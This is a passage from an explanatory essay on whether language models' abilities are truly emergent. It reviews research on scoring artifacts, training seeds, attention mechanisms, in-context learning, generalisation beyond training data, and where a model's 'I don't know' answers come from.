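This assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which is not strictly true. The table shows the result for a ten-token answer.

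| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, errors are independent, and the answer counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that improves from 50% to 70% accuracy per token makes two fewer errors per answer on average, but its score rises only from about 0.1% to 3%. On a test of 100 questions, the 50% model would get nothing right about nine times in ten, so it would seem to lack the ability altogether. A steady improvement from 80% to 99% per token raises the score from about 11% to 90%, which looks like a breakthrough.

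Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems by the number of wrong tokens, and the scores then improved fairly smoothly instead of in jumps. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the right option highest.

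Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 when the sum is 9724, only one token may be wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also point to tasks, such as translation from French to English, where jumps in performance remained under scores that give partial credit. Scoring therefore explains many of the reported jumps but hasn't been shown to explain all of them.

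### Jumps that survive a change of metric

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes models that performed near chance on some tests and began to improve only when their pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The turning point remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. This suggests that an ability can depend on how well a model predicts text, regardless of the model's size. However, Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and co-workers in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in their abilities.

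Chance also affects whether a model acquires an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. As size increased, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, while the share of successful models rose gradually. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

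Someone who trains only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on luck. Berti and colleagues describe work by Sun and Wang, who compared thousands of published models and found no sharp transitions on any of twelve benchmarks. The same variation may also explain this result, because a trend across many models can be gradual even if individual models learn abruptly.

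Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found an internal change behind some of the jumps. They used saved copies of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, trained from ten random seeds at each size. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, all the models with 160 million parameters or more succeeded, but some of the smaller ones never did. In a single training run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved copies.

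At the same point, some of the model's attention heads learned to attend to the relevant earlier tokens. The researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the copy saved just after the jump and imposed them on the copy saved just before it. This restored most of the missing performance. The models were small and the tasks simple, but scoring alone can't explain these jumps, because the probability itself and the mechanism behind it both changed abruptly.

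### Learning from examples in the prompt

A model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024) that in-context learning accounts for most supposedly emergent abilities. They tested 20 models on 22 tasks, 14 of which earlier researchers had classed as emergent in GPT-3. Without examples or instruction tuning, the largest GPT-3 model showed a clear emergent ability on only two tasks. One tested knowledge of Hinduism, which depends on memory, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words.

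Lu and colleagues also propose that instruction tuning teaches a model to use an instruction much as it would use examples. They compared GPT-J, an untuned model given examples, with Flan-T5-large, a smaller instruction-tuned model given none. On 16 of 21 tasks, either both models did clearly better than chance or neither did. This fits the proposal, but it could also mean that some tasks are easier than others.

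Models acquire in-context learning by predicting text, so this explanation still depends on prediction. The explanation is relevant to P(True), which stayed near 50% in the Anthropic experiments unless the prompt contained examples. P(True) may be listed as an emergent ability partly because larger models make better use of those examples.

Berti and colleagues question whether these findings are still relevant, since newer models do far better at mathematics and science. But those models have also had much more post-training, so their scores don't show what an untuned model can do without examples. However, Lu and colleagues' suggestion that their findings apply to any model that hallucinates, regardless of its size, has not held up well.

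### Going beyond the training text

"Emergent" can also describe an ability that nobody trained a model for directly. Rogers and Luccioni (2024) point out in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* that this could mean either that the training text contained nothing relevant to the ability, or that it did but the developers didn't know. For example, ChatGPT can produce plausible chess moves, but the web contains a vast number of chess games.

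To establish that an ability fits the stricter meaning, researchers would have to show that nothing in the training text could have taught it. Rogers and Luccioni say that no method for this exists. Searching for exact matches is not enough, because even a newly written test may closely resemble something in the training text, and that text may include material that was never public. In *A sanity check on emergent properties*, Rogers concludes that researchers have not established that models generalise beyond their training data.

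Most abilities are hard to test by this standard, but information about a model's own gaps is an exception. The writers of the training text could not have recorded which facts a future model would fail to retain, though their writing may show which subjects are obscure. On the factual questions where Ashuach and colleagues' two models differed, a model's own activity predicted its success better than the other model's activity did. Both models had read the same questions, so the questions' obscurity can't fully explain this.

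This information still comes from training, since the loss for each token depends on what the model fails to predict. But its presence shows that a model can learn information about itself that no sentence in its training text states.

### A stricter definition

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that an ability isn't emergent just because scores jump or because the model wasn't directly trained for it. In physics, a property is emergent when a simpler description of a system can predict its behaviour. For example, engineers can use quantities such as pressure to predict how water flows, without following every molecule. For a language model, Krakauer and colleagues would require evidence of a simplified internal representation that explains the ability.

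They ask for internal evidence because models absorb so much structured knowledge in training. A crystal's properties come from simple parts that follow simple rules, but training adjusts every part of a model individually, so it could build an impressive ability piece by piece with no simplification.

OthelloGPT, a model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, is a possible case of emergence. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. However, a later study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the model uses the representation to predict moves.

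Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and ask whether a simple mechanism tracks an ability, whether changing it changes the behaviour, and whether it predicts the behaviour without reference to the rest of the network. The unknown-name features in Gemma 2 meet the first two conditions, but activating similar features in Claude 3.5 Haiku was not enough to produce a refusal. Such features are evidently part of a larger mechanism, so they meet the standard only partly.

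### What the capabilities of 2026 settle

By 2026, models could carry out long tasks with little supervision. Piper describes asking Claude to change the code of a video game. When the game crashed, Claude found a screenshot of the error message, identified the cause and fixed it. The training text probably didn't contain that exact fault in that modified game, so Claude could not have fixed it just by repeating stored sentences. But a reader of Piper's article suggested that Claude does well on small programs of a kind common in its training data, so the example doesn't show how far a model can go beyond familiar methods.

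A computer-checked proof of an open problem is a stronger test. A system can't copy a published answer, because there isn't one, and a computer checks each step, so a proof can't pass just by sounding convincing. A system that produces such a proof is doing more than rearranging statements people have already made.

The proof may recombine known techniques, as human proofs do. If recombining can produce new mathematics, a critic who points to it has not identified a limit.

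Rogers and Luccioni's concern about the source of an ability still applies, because the training text might include unpublished work on the problem. Checking a proof by computer can show that it is correct, but it can't show where the ideas in the proof came from.

Successes like these also can't show what prediction alone produces, because the leading companies also train their systems with reinforcement learning. That training can reward a correct proof whether or not it resembles anything in the pretraining text. It might teach the system new methods, or it might make the system use more often the methods that the base model already used occasionally. The finished proof could result from either.

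A better test would give the same problems to a system before and after reinforcement learning, with the same number of attempts and the same proof checker. The number of attempts matters because a base model assigns some probability, however small, to almost any text, including a correct proof. Even this test would not isolate the effect of predicting human writing if the base model's training text contained proofs or reasoning by earlier AI systems. The weakness of old base models is also inconclusive, because GPT-2's invented history is only one small model's response to one prompt and doesn't show what its training objective rules out.

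### Which parts of "I don't know" come from prediction

A correct "I don't know" depends on several things that models acquire in different ways. The table lists each one and the sense, if any, in which it is emergent.

| Part | What accounts for it | Whether it is emergent |
|---|---|---|
| The words themselves | Predicting text in which people use them | No, the text teaches them directly |
| Calibrated variation among answers | Predicting text, because the loss penalises miscalibration | Arises without direct training, but small models have it too |
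| A signal that a name or fact is unfamiliar | Predicting text, probably because the signal helps with recall | Arises without direct training, and in Pythia appeared only above a certain size |
| Using the words when the signal is present | Mainly post-training | No, where developers train it directly |
| How confident the model must be to answer | Post-training and the prompt | No |
| Admitting ignorance about subjects absent from the post-training examples | Post-training, perhaps using signals from pretraining | Arises without direct training on those subjects, where it occurs |

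Prediction of ordinary text explains the connection between the signal and the words least well. Whether people admit ignorance in that text depends on their own knowledge and manners, so a base model has little reason to connect "I don't know" with gaps in its own knowledge. But it might still pick up the connection through in-context learning if a prompt paired the phrase with questions that this particular model gets wrong, and correct answers with the rest. The test would have to use new questions on other subjects, since the model might otherwise have learned only which topics call for the phrase.

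Abstention can also appear to emerge suddenly because of how researchers count it. Suppose training raises the probability of "I don't know" from 45% to 55% for each question in a set, and the remaining probability belongs to a single wrong answer. If the model always gives its most probable reply, its abstention rate on those questions would rise from 0% to 100%, although the underlying probability had changed by only ten percentage points.
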